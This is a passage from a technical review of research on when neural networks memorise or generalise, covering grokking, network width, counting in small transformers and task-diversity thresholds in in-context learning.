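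This is the clearest evidence that width can switch a network between memorising and generalising, but it covers only small networks and a narrow range of dataset sizes. It also shares a weakness with Kataria's boundary, because Huang and colleagues inferred the critical size from final test accuracy and didn't measure how efficient each solution was at each width. Power and colleagues had already found that the time needed to generalise grows as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues saw runs near their threshold stay at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. If narrow networks also generalise more slowly, that could explain some of the difference between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs.

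A better method would be to start with networks that have already generalised and continue training them on smaller and smaller subsets, as Varma and colleagues did. They note that this reaches the final outcome much faster than training from scratch. Repeating it at several widths would show whether the critical size falls.

Huang and colleagues also found that the width a network needs to generalise depends on what else it has to learn. They mixed 3,000 addition pairs with thousands of subtraction pairs that had random answers, which a network can only memorise. These networks had to be about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone to do well on unseen additions. The researchers suggest that a network which must memorise the subtractions anyway will keep memorising the additions too until it has plenty of spare capacity. They reported the best of three seeds at each size,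 so the figure compares the sizes at which generalisation becomes possible rather than typical.

### A race between memorising and generalising

Comparing costs can explain which solution a network ends up with, but not why some networks memorise first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye treat this as a question of speed. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for a prime modulus, with ten seeds per setting. They varied the embedding length from 10 to 1,000 and gave each feed-forward layer four times as many hidden units as the embedding length.

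They first measured how much a network can memorise by training networks on random answers, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table for modulus 113 contains 6,328 pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so memorising that half takes roughly 43,000 bits. A network with about 55,000 parameters should be barely large enough to do this.

Many networks above that size generalised straight away, so capacity alone does not determine whether a network memorises first. The smallest networks learned neither solution within the training budget, somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, and only even larger ones memorised before generalising.

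Song and Ye then measured two times for each size of network: how long it took to fit random answers with the same information content, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. Over the range they tested, the time to memorise closely followed the formula

T_mem ≈ 12 · e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the table would fill. A table that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise. Doubling the number of parameters reduces f to a quarter, and the time falls to about 190 epochs. The time to generalise also falls as networks grow, but their fit suggests that doubling the parameters only cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. Memorising is therefore slower than generalising in small networks and overtakes it as they get larger.

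The size at which the two times were equal was a good predictor of the size at which all ten seeds began to memorise first. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the actual sizes were about 32% smaller. This strongly supports the idea of a race, but the gap between predicted and actual sizes changed with the training settings, so the prediction needs recalibrating each time. A network may also have been partly memorising while Song and Ye measured how fast it generalised, so the two times aren't fully independent.

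According to Song and Ye's formulas, memorising time levels off at a few epochs in very large networks while generalising time keeps falling, so generalising can become faster again. They predicted that for prime moduli above about 168, which also have larger training sets, memorising would not be reliably faster at any network size. In their experiments, all ten seeds still memorised first at a few sizes for moduli 173, 181 and 191, but at no size for 193, 197 or 199, so the predicted threshold was roughly right but slightly low.

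These results fit better with those of Huang and colleagues than they may seem to. Song and Ye trained on half of each table, which is more than 4,600 pairs even for their smallest prime. With that much data, Huang and colleagues found no dip in accuracy either. In this range, width affects how a network learns the rule, but nearly every network that is large enough learns it.

The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with Kataria's result. The number of parameters in Song and Ye's transformers grows roughly with the square of the width, so their fit implies that doubling the width makes generalisation more than four times faster, compared with 1.2 times in Kataria's formula. The difference may arise because their sweep includes much narrower networks, where extra width probably helps most, or because their networks have attention. Neither exponent can safely be applied to a different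 architecture.

When a network generalises also depends on the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that networks generalise after memorising only if the memorising solution needs larger weights than the generalising one, because weight decay then favours the generalising one. In its experiments, all 20 runs on modular multiplication memorised first and generalised later. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few particular bits of the input contain an odd number of ones, the generalising solution had the larger weights, and networks generalised no later than they memorised.

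### Memorising and generalising in the same layer

Doshi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single layer can memorise and generalise at once. They trained networks with a hidden layer of 500 units on half of the addition table for modulus 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced at random. A network can only learn these wrong answers by memorising them, because they don't follow from the rule. Without weight decay, the networks learned nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

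To find out which units did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each unit's weights followed a single wave. They broke the weights down into waves of different frequencies with amplitudes F_k and calculated the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ|F_k|⁴ ÷ (Σ|F_k|²)²

This measure is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/p when all p components are equally strong. The units split into a high-value group and a low-value group. The researchers then removed units one at a time. When they removed the least wave-like units first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers and stayed accurate on unseen pairs. Removing the most wave-like units first made it lose its accuracy on unseen pairs, but it still gave the wrong answers.

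Weight decay changed the balance between the two groups. With enough of it, nearly all units became wave-like, and the network gave the correct answer even for training pairs with wrong labels. Test accuracy was then close to 100%, and training accuracy was about 65%. Too much weight decay destroyed both solutions. Doshi and colleagues mapped these outcomes across 17 amounts of data and 19 levels of noise, but they kept the width at 500, so their results don't establish whether a wider layer would have had more room for both solutions.

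Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units on addition modulo 113, with wrong answers in the training data and one seed by default. As the layer widened, accuracy on unseen pairs first fell, around the width at which the network could just fit every wrong answer, and then rose again at larger widths. This pattern is known as **double descent**.

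Stronger weight decay moved this turning point to larger widths, so a network that is wide enough to memorise everything under light weight decay may not be under heavy weight decay. A sweep over width at a single strength of weight decay could therefore find a boundary that depends as much on the decay as on the width.

Liu and Lu also found that a network can learn the rule and still have poor test accuracy. They kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network got almost all unseen pairs right. The original weights already contained the rule, but the parts that stored the wrong answers interfered with it. Some of the benefit of width in these experiments may therefore come from reducing this interference rather than from learning the rule better.

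In Liu and Lu's networks, removing whole units worked less well than filtering their frequencies, which suggests that the same ReLU units often carry both the rule and the noise. Doshi and colleagues found a clean separation in units that square their inputs, but it may not extend to the ReLU units in most other experiments. This makes it harder to say how much of a layer's width a network uses for each solution.

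### Changing the learning rule at a fixed width

*Grokking Can Be Steered* keeps the architecture the same and changes only the learning rule, the method for turning errors into changes to the weights. Standard training and most of the alternatives led to generalisation, but networks trained with four of the rules fitted all the training pairs while their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs.

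The four included feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, and sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. The paper's explanation is that weight decay normally removes weights that have no effect on the training answers, but a learning rule that doesn't follow the true gradient can keep them in place. At the end of training, the average amount of this surplus weight was between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that generalised and between 26 and 135 for those that memorised.

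The surplus weight didn't predict which seeds would generalise under a given learning rule, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Training stopped at 15,000 epochs, so, as in Kataria's sweep, the memorising networks might have generalised later. But networks with standard training had generalised long before then. In this experiment the learning rule had a far greater effect than width had in Kataria's sweep.

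Among the rules that did generalise, the algorithm appeared to be the same each time. What changed was how many units took part. The paper estimates this from the size a_j of each unit's outgoing weights:

effective number of units = (Σa_j)² ÷ Σa_j²

A layer's effective size equals its full width if all its units have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one unit has nonzero outgoing weights. With standard training, the first hidden layer had an effective size of 154 units out of 256. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit received an equally strong learning signal raised it to 254.

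Widening the layer made the difference much larger. At 2,048 units, standard training gave an effective size of 332, while the rescaled version gave 2,046. Making the layer eight times as wide therefore only about doubled the number of units a standard network effectively used. A unit falls out of use when its learning signal is weak compared with the weight decay acting on it, and extra width doesn't prevent this.

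This could help explain why width has so little effect once a network is large enough, but it needs testing in other sweeps. The networks in this comparison added weight decay to the gradient before the optimiser rescaled it, whereas Kataria and Huang and colleagues used AdamW, which applies the decay separately. In one of the paper's transformers trained with AdamW, the effective size was 91% of the layer even without equal learning signals.

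The effective size also fell during training, from almost the full width of the layer when the network first fitted its training pairs to at most about 60% to 67% of it by the time the network generalised. Random starting weights are all of similar size, so a network that had learned nothing would also have a large effective size. The drop therefore doesn't show that memorising needs more of the layer than the rule does. To measure how much width memorising needs, the researchers would have to remove units while the network was still memorising and see how many training answers it lost.

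## Counting tokens: separating feed-forward width from the attention mechanism

In most of the modular-addition sweeps, one number sets the size of several layers, so it is hard to tell which layer matters. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) varied the embedding length, the number of feed-forward units and the attention mechanism independently, using a task simple enough to allow this.

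A small transformer can count in two ways. In **relation-based counting**, attention compares the tokens, and the feed-forward layer only converts the result into a count. In **inventory-based counting**, attention only pools the tokens, and the feed-forward layer has a detector for every token type.

### The task and the network

In the histogram task, the network receives a sequence of L letters from an alphabet of T letters. At each position, it must output how often that position's letter occurs in the whole sequence. In a talk on this work, *Phase transitions between mechanisms in small models of transformers*, Behrens (2025) gives the example A C C A A, for which the correct output is 3 2 2 3 3.

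The network is a one-layer transformer with p ReLU units and embeddings of length d. It outputs a score for each possible count from 1 to L. A direct connection adds each position's own embedding to the mixture of embeddings it receives.

The experiments compare three kinds of mixing, each with and without softmax, the step that makes the mixing weights positive and scales them to sum to one. In dot-product attention, the weight on each token depends on how well its embedding matches that of the current position. The second kind adds a start-of-sequence token to dot-product attention, an extra symbol that comes before every sequence. The third is fixed mixing, which Behrens and colleagues call linear. Its weights are learned during training but are then the same for every sequence. This resembles an attention rate of 0 in the modular-addition experiments, except that the constants there were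 not learned.

### Counting by comparison

Suppose the input is a start token followed by A C C A A, and each letter attends equally to the start token and every matching letter, including itself, and barely at all to the rest. At an A, the attention is split between three As and the start token, so the start token gets ¼. At a C, it gets ⅓. In general, if a letter occurs n times, the start token gets 1/(n + 1) of the attention.

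The feed-forward layer only has to read this share, whichever letter it comes from, so one hidden unit is enough. It may seem odd that one unit can choose between ten answers, but the final step can do the choosing. If the unit's value is h, and m_c = 1/(c + 1) is the value expected for a count of c, the final step can give that count the score

2·m_c·h − m_c² = h² − (h − m_c)²

Since h² is the same for every count, the count whose expected value is closest to h gets the highest score. At an A, h is 0.25 and the network outputs 3.

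The start token matters because softmax makes the weights sum to one. Without it, the matching letters would share a total weight of 1 however many there were. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in which repeating a whole sequence doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. A start token fixes this because it still appears only once when the rest of the sequence is repeated.

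Without softmax, dot-product attention doesn't need a start token to count by comparison. If every matching letter has weight 1 and every other letter has weight 0, the total weight at an A is 3, the number of As. A hidden unit can recover this total by adding up all the coordinates and correcting for the position's own embedding.

### Counting with an inventory

Fixed mixing can't compare letters because its weights don't depend on them. Suppose every weight is ⅕ and the embeddings are at right angles, so each letter has its own coordinate. Every position in A C C A A then receives the same mixture, 0.6 in the A coordinate and 0.4 in the C coordinate. The direct connection adds 1 to the coordinate of the position's own letter.

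Each hidden unit is a detector for one letter. It takes that letter's coordinate, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU:

| Letter at the position | A coordinate | C coordinate | A detector | C detector | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

Only the detector for the position's own letter can be active, and its value is the count divided by five. The final step treats all the detectors alike and picks the nearest count. The network also needs detectors for letters that do not occur in this sequence, so it needs T hidden units in all.

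These detectors amount to a stored table, but inventory-based counting is still a generalising solution because the table has one entry per letter rather than one per sequence. With 32 letters and ten positions, 32 detectors can handle all 32¹⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion. A letter that never occurred in training would be a problem because it would have no detector. With relation-based counting, the same hidden unit would work for a new letter, as long as the letter's embedding matched itself and not the others.

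### How large the network has to be

Behrens and colleagues prove by construction that suitable weights exist at certain sizes. The table gives these sizes for an alphabet of T letters, with the values for T = 32 in brackets.

| Mixing | Strategy | Embedding length d | Hidden units p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product, softmax, start token | Relation-based | T (32) | 1 |
| The same, with softmax suppressing errors | Relation-based | ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2 (8) | 1 |
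| Dot-product, softmax, no start token | Inventory-based | T (32) | T (32) |
| Fixed | Inventory-based | T (32) | T (32) |

These sizes are sufficient, but the constructions don't prove that smaller networks must fail. A cleverer arrangement of weights might need less.

An embedding length of T lets the embeddings of all the letters be at right angles to each other. With a shorter embedding, some of them must overlap, so a position with an A also picks up a little of the other letters. Small errors are harmless because counts are whole numbers, so the network only has to tell 3 from 4, for example.

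With fixed mixing, if any two letters overlap by at most ε, each non-matching letter can raise or lower the apparent count by up to ε. In a sequence of L = 10 letters, a letter that occurs once has nine non-matching letters and a letter that occurs twice has eight, so the network could confuse these counts unless 17ε is less than 1. The Welch bound, a general limit on how close to right angles a set of vectors can be, shows that 32 letters need at least 29 dimensions to meet this condition. Near-orthogonality therefore lowers the required dimension by at most three in the worst case.

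Dot-product attention relaxes the limit much more. Without softmax, a non-matching letter with overlap ε gets attention weight ε, and a detector for the correct letter picks up only a fraction ε of that. The error per letter is at most ε², so overlaps of up to about ⅓ are tolerable. By the same bound, the minimum falls from 29 dimensions to 8, although 8 may not be achievable.

Softmax can suppress the errors further, because it turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Six coordinates are enough to give each of the 32 letters and the start token a different pattern of plus and minus ones. The dot product of a pattern with itself is 6, and with any other pattern it is at most 4. If the network multiplies these scores by 5, a matching letter gets at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of a non-matching one. Two more coordinates can handle the start token, for a total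 of eight.

This also works for longer sequences if the scores are large enough, but larger scores require larger weights. Yehudai and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. At a fixed embedding length, a larger alphabet forces some embeddings closer together, so the network must respond more strongly to small differences between them.

Language models can't avoid overlapping embeddings. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an embedding length of 8,192.

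### What the trained networks learned

Behrens and colleagues trained the different designs on sequences of ten letters from an alphabet of 32. They varied d and p over a grid and ran each setting five times. They generated new sequences throughout training, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Their maps mark the settings that reached 100% accuracy and those that exceeded 99%, alongside the sizes the constructions require.

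The trained networks largely behaved as the constructions predicted. With fixed mixing, they needed about as many hidden units as letters to count perfectly, whereas networks with dot-product attention and a start token could do so with far fewer. Combining softmax with a start token also made networks more robust when the embedding was short. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025), the published version, concludes that the trained networks closely match the predicted regimes.

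The constructions guarantee 100% accuracy, including on sequences where all the overlaps push the count the same way. In a typical sequence some of these errors cancel, so a network too small for the guarantee could still exceed 99%.

For some designs, perfect counting is good evidence of which strategy the network uses. A network with fixed mixing cannot compare letters during mixing, so if it counts perfectly, it must be using something like an inventory. A network with one hidden unit has too few for 32 detectors, so if it counts perfectly, it must be getting the count from attention. The strategy is harder to infer in modular addition, where full attention permits both Clock and Pizza, so researchers have to rely on measurements of the trained network.

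Behrens and colleagues also examined whether attention in the trained networks treated matching letters differently from other letters, and how the feed-forward layer responded to mixtures of embeddings. They found evidence of both strategies.

A network with dot-product attention, a start token and at least 32 dimensions and 32 hidden units is large enough to use either strategy. Perfect accuracy can't show which one it uses, and Behrens and colleagues leave open how much such networks rely on each. Some may use both, with attention giving extra weight to matching letters and detectors taking the result as input.

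Removing hidden units one at a time from a trained network could show which solution it learned. In a pure inventory, removing a unit should ruin the count for one letter and leave the others intact. In a relation-based network whose readout is spread over many units, removing one should affect all letters about equally. Repeating this at several widths would show whether extra feed-forward units make training favour an inventory or only make one possible.

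### Why another study needs a much wider layer

Yehudai and colleagues studied a similar task, in which the network reports how often the last token in a sequence occurs. Their two solutions resemble those of Behrens and colleagues. Histogram pools the tokens and extracts the relevant count, which requires an embedding with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. CountAttend attends mostly to matching tokens and works with far fewer dimensions.

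Yet CountAttend needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the sequence length, while relation-based counting needs only one hidden unit. CountAttend needs the width because its attention produces 1/n but the network must output n, so the feed-forward layer has to calculate a reciprocal. ReLU units can only approximate this curve with straight pieces, and longer sequences need more pieces. The networks of Behrens and colleagues avoid the reciprocal, and therefore the wide hidden layer, by having more outputs, with a separate score for each count.

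*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same difference in a network with no feed-forward layer. The network counts the spaces in a text of up to L characters. If it uses softmax attention and outputs the count as a single number, rounded to the nearest integer, its weights must grow with L. If it instead outputs a separate score for each count, the weights can stay bounded, but the network must store an output vector for every count, and the gap between the highest and second-highest scores shrinks as L grows. The worked example above has this problem too, since the start token's share falls by 0.17 between counts of 1 and 2, but by only 0.009 between 9 and 10.

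Shaffy and colleagues saw the same difference in trained networks that normalise the attention output. Weights grew with L when the output was a single number, but with separate scores they stayed bounded while the gaps shrank. The number of hidden units needed for counting therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the attention mechanism.

Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch, with embedding lengths of 16, 32 and 64, vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens and sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. Errors increased as the vocabulary grew, but more slowly with longer embeddings. They describe this as a sharp transition where the vocabulary size equals the embedding length, but they also describe a steady decline, with accuracy falling to the level of guessing only once the vocabulary was sufficiently larger than the embedding length. We would expect a gradual decline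 if slightly overlapping embeddings caused only small errors.

After training on sequences of 50 tokens, their networks also made errors that grew rapidly as sequences lengthened to 400 tokens. A solution can therefore generalise to new sequences of the same length without generalising to other lengths. One possible explanation is that the networks learned an inventory that relies on averages, since an average of 0.6 means a count of 3 in a sequence of five but 6 in a sequence of ten. Yehudai and colleagues did not identify which strategy their networks had learned.

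### From possible solutions to learned ones

Shaffy and colleagues acknowledge that their results show "which parameters exist, not that training finds them". The constructions for relation-based and inventory-based counting have the same limitation. When both methods are possible, which one the network learns may depend on which part of the network learns first.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) provides some evidence on this from a different task, in which small transformers learned to recognise a formal language based on the occurrence of tokens. Gradient descent learned the output layer before the attention weights. If the same happened in the histogram task, a network with enough hidden units might develop an inventory before its attention learned to compare letters. Extra width could then make the inventory more likely, even though the network could still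 implement comparison. This is speculative, because the order of learning may differ between tasks.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), which studied the histogram task itself, also found that useful attention took time to develop. It trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 16 tokens drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 12. Early in training, the network gave nearly the same count at every position. Even so, answering 2 everywhere would be right about 37% of the time. The network later developed a clear attention pattern in its first layer. Because the network outputs its answers one at a time, this pattern may serve to find the right input token, so it isn't necessarily evidence of relation-based counting.

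The type of mixing also affects how quickly a network learns, and the better choice depends on the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares transformers with MLP-Mixer, an architecture that mixes tokens using learned weights that are the same for every input. MLP-Mixer learned a linear-map task about ten times faster than a transformer, but did worse at predicting cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to their neighbours. The paper suggests that MLP-Mixer had to learn the same local pattern separately at each position, whereas attention could represent it directly.

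Smaller networks can be harder to train even when a solution exists. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that must find an informative token among many others and recall its label. With shorter embeddings, the network could store more associations for its size but needed more training examples to learn them. If counting involves a similar trade-off, training may find the relation-based solution less easily with 8 dimensions than with 32, even though suitable weights exist at both sizes.

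## Memorising or generalising in sequence prediction, language models and image generators

In the addition and counting experiments, researchers had to test a network or examine its internals to find out what it had learned. For some other tasks, we can write down in advance what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would each predict for any input, then check which one a trained network resembles.

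Most of these tasks involve **in-context learning**, where a network works out what to do from examples in its input (the prompt), without any change to its weights.

### Two ideal predictors for the same prompt

Suppose a prompt contains pairs (x_j, y_j). Each x_j is a list of D random numbers, and y_j = w·x_j plus some noise, where w is a hidden list of D numbers, fixed throughout the prompt. The network has to predict y for a new x, so it has to estimate w.

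Each possible w is a task. The training prompts use only M different tasks, but every prompt has new inputs and new noise, so the network can't succeed by memorising prompts. It can still memorise the M tasks, and a memorising solution here is one that does well on new prompts from those tasks but badly on new tasks.

The ideal memorising predictor assumes that the training tasks w₁, …, w_M are the only ones that exist. It checks how well each of them fits the examples in the prompt and averages them, with more weight on those that fit better:

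ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights p_i sum to one.

The ideal generalising predictor assumes that w could be anything in the family from which the training tasks came. If each number in w comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

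ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix.

With D = 1, a task is the slope of a line. Suppose the two training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that every example has x = 1 and happens to have no noise. After n examples with output y, the memorising estimate of the slope is tanh(4ny) and the generalising estimate is ny/(n + 0.25).

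| True slope | Examples in the prompt | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (a training task) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 (a new task) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 (a new task) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The memorising predictor does better on the training task because it needs only one example to identify the slope. On the new task, it settles on the nearest slope from its training, and more examples only increase its confidence in that wrong answer. The generalising predictor gets closer to the correct slope, 0.4, with every example.

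### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained transformers with both predictors, using D = 8 and up to about a million training tasks. Their main network had eight layers and an embedding length of 128.

The network performed like the memorising predictor with up to about 64 tasks, then gradually moved towards ridge regression as the number of tasks increased. This was surprising because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so the network did worse on them than it could have.

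The change was gradual, so to locate a threshold they increased the amount of training with the number of tasks fixed. More training made the network less like ridge regression when there were about 16,000 tasks, but more like it when there were about 33,000. They put the **task-diversity threshold** between these numbers and argued that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited training data.

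An inability to tell so many training tasks apart can't fully explain the network's success on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation with a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which surrounds each training task with a cloud of similar tasks. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better than this predictor.

The effect of width depended on the size of the network. A smaller network, with four layers and an embedding length of 64, had a threshold between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Lengthening its embedding or adding layers raised the threshold, so the network needed more tasks to generalise. Lengthening the main network's embedding had no effect. Raventós and colleagues changed embedding length and depth separately, but they used the GPT-2 architecture, where the feed-forward layers are normally four times as wide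 as the embedding. Lengthening the embedding therefore probably widened those layers too.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied only the width of the feed-forward layers, which had 32, 256 or 512 units. The embedding length was always 64 and each layer had one attention head. Wider layers led to more memorising at the same number of tasks and amount of training.

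They found this with regression and two other kinds of task. In one, the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The ideal memoriser works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The ideal generaliser counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count and gives each type a probability proportional to the result. In the other task, the network labels an item, which it can do by remembering labels from training or by copying one from the prompt.

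To measure where a network falls between the two predictors, they used

relative distance = ½ + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) ÷ (2·d(G, M))

where d is a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, h is the network, G is the generaliser and M is the memoriser. The result is 0 if the network matches the generaliser and 1 if it matches the memoriser.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the choice as a trade-off between loss (error on the training data) and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors, with the log odds in favour of memorising given by

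η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is than the generaliser's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run them. The memoriser needs a list of all the training tasks, so K_M grows with the number of tasks, while K_G doesn't. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

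Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the memoriser's lower loss counts for more and the network may switch to memorising. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the switch comes later. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorising comes first.

In this account, width affects the result through β, which sets how heavily complexity is penalised. The result is sensitive to β. In an invented example where the memoriser has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the generaliser 1,000, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from about 47 to 17. If α is 0.5, the network then switches to memorising about eight times sooner.

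The formula fits well. Across 72 sets of conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested it on the rest. In the regression task, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. But in three of the classification conditions, it fitted well only after they multiplied the estimated size of the generaliser's code by five.

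The formula is much less informative about why width matters. The value of β was fitted separately for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it. The paper reports that β falls exponentially as the layer widens, but three widths are too few to distinguish an exponential from other falling curves.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite effect in modular addition, where wider networks needed less data to generalise. The two results are compatible because the effect of extra width depends on which solution benefits more from it. In modular addition, the rule probably benefits more, because narrow networks struggle to apply it. Counting balls is simple enough for a narrow network, so most of the extra width is available for storing urns.

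Studies disagree about the effect of very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network for up to 2 million steps and found the same threshold, with networks above it continuing to approach ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. In the urn experiment, a network trained on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and one trained on 512 tasks for 10 million steps both eventually switched to memorising. If this happens generally, the task-diversity threshold depends partly on how long the network is trained, like the boundary in Kataria's sweep.

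However, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows for a threshold that is permanent in practice. With enough training tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so ΔL is close to zero and the time to switch could approach infinity. Their urn experiments don't show whether this happens, because they used far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues used near the threshold in their regression experiments.

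### Capacity or learning speed?

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that a task-diversity threshold depends on which solution the network learns first. The simplest alternative explanation is that the network runs out of capacity to memorise.

The network receives 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then one of the same items again without its label. It can supply the missing label by recalling it from training or by copying it from the prompt, and only copying works for new items. The network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network with 512 units in each hidden layer. It learned to recall labels when trained on far fewer than about 10,000 labelled items, and to copy them when trained on far more.

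This task is useful because attention does the copying and the feed-forward network does the recalling. Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which the two parts work separately and the network adds their scores. Two numbers describe its attention: β, which sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w, which sets how much the copied label counts. (This β is unrelated to the complexity exponent of Wurgaft and colleagues.) Early in training, they change according to

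dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)·w·e^β

where N is the number of labelled items in the prompt and c₂ is between 0 and 1. The important term is c, the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the feed-forward network memorises the items. Both equations are multiplied by c, so memorising slows down the learning of attention. If the feed-forward network finishes memorising first, there is no error left for attention to correct, and the network never learns to copy.

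The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the attention strength at the start of training. They measured the time needed to memorise K items and found that it grows roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

K* ∝ N^1.43 · e^(−1.43β₀)

If the prompt is twice as long, the network needs about 2.7 times as many training items before it learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy tested this in the full transformer and measured an exponent of 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43.

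The other factor makes the threshold depend on attention strength. Raising β₀ by 0.1 should lower the threshold by about 13%, because attention that already slightly favours matching items learns to copy sooner. None of the six tests the paper describes on the full transformer varied β₀ directly. But with 9,666 training items, close to the threshold, some of about 250 seeds learned to copy fairly early and others never did within 450,000 steps, with few in between. Differences in β₀ between seeds would explain this split.

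They also tested whether the transformer generalised because it lacked the capacity to memorise. The feed-forward network alone could memorise 50,000 items, the most they tried and about five times the threshold. So the transformer generalised at 10,000 items even though it had room to memorise them.

This is strong evidence that capacity doesn't set the threshold in this network, but it doesn't rule out a role for width. The main experiments kept the feed-forward width at 512. If a wider network memorises faster, as Song and Ye found in modular division, the threshold should rise with width even when capacity is plentiful. That would match the result of Wurgaft and colleagues, so we can't tell from their experiment whether capacity or memorisation speed explains it.

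To separate them, we need to change the speed of learning without changing the architecture. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this with sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A two-layer transformer can memorise the training chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can estimate the probability of each next symbol from the sequence itself, which works for any chain.

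The network went on to memorise its training chains when there were fewer than about 94, and learned the general method when there were more. Slowing the training of only the attention weights that the general method needs roughly doubled this threshold, without changing the architecture or its capacity. Telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing the attention weights is the cleaner test, because identifying the chains also gives the network extra information.

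Capacity seems to matter at a much higher threshold, which the paper estimates at about 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, the network generalises first and memorises later. Above 7,000, it should keep generalising however long it trains. The 7,000 figure is less certain because it depends on extrapolating how long networks take to switch, but a separate count of the chains they had memorised gave a consistent estimate.

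Speed and capacity can therefore each explain a different threshold, and which one is visible depends on how long the network trained. After a short run, the lower threshold is visible. After a very long run, many networks above that threshold will have gone back to memorising, so the visible boundary will be closer to the limit set by capacity.

### What strong attention does in these tasks

In the Markov-chain networks that use the general method, the second attention layer attends selectively to earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them. The memorising method spreads attention across the whole sequence and averages the information into a summary of which chain is present. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another sequence, the network made its predictions using the other sequence's chain.

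Strong attention to particular items therefore goes with generalising both here and in Nguyen and Reddy's copying task. In these tasks, attention searches the current prompt, so a perfect match is relevant new information. Very concentrated attention returns a memorised example in Alemanno's model because it searches stored training examples instead.

Weight decay can also favour either memorising or generalising. Raventós and colleagues found that it lowered the task-diversity threshold, which favoured generalising. But when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention weights much more heavily than the feed-forward weights, networks that had learned to copy gradually lost the ability. Copying needs a large w, and the penalty keeps shrinking it. Once the feed-forward network has memorised enough labels, the remaining error is too small to counteract the penalty.

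### How much a language model can memorise

Nobody can write down the ideal generaliser for ordinary text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by first training models on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise.

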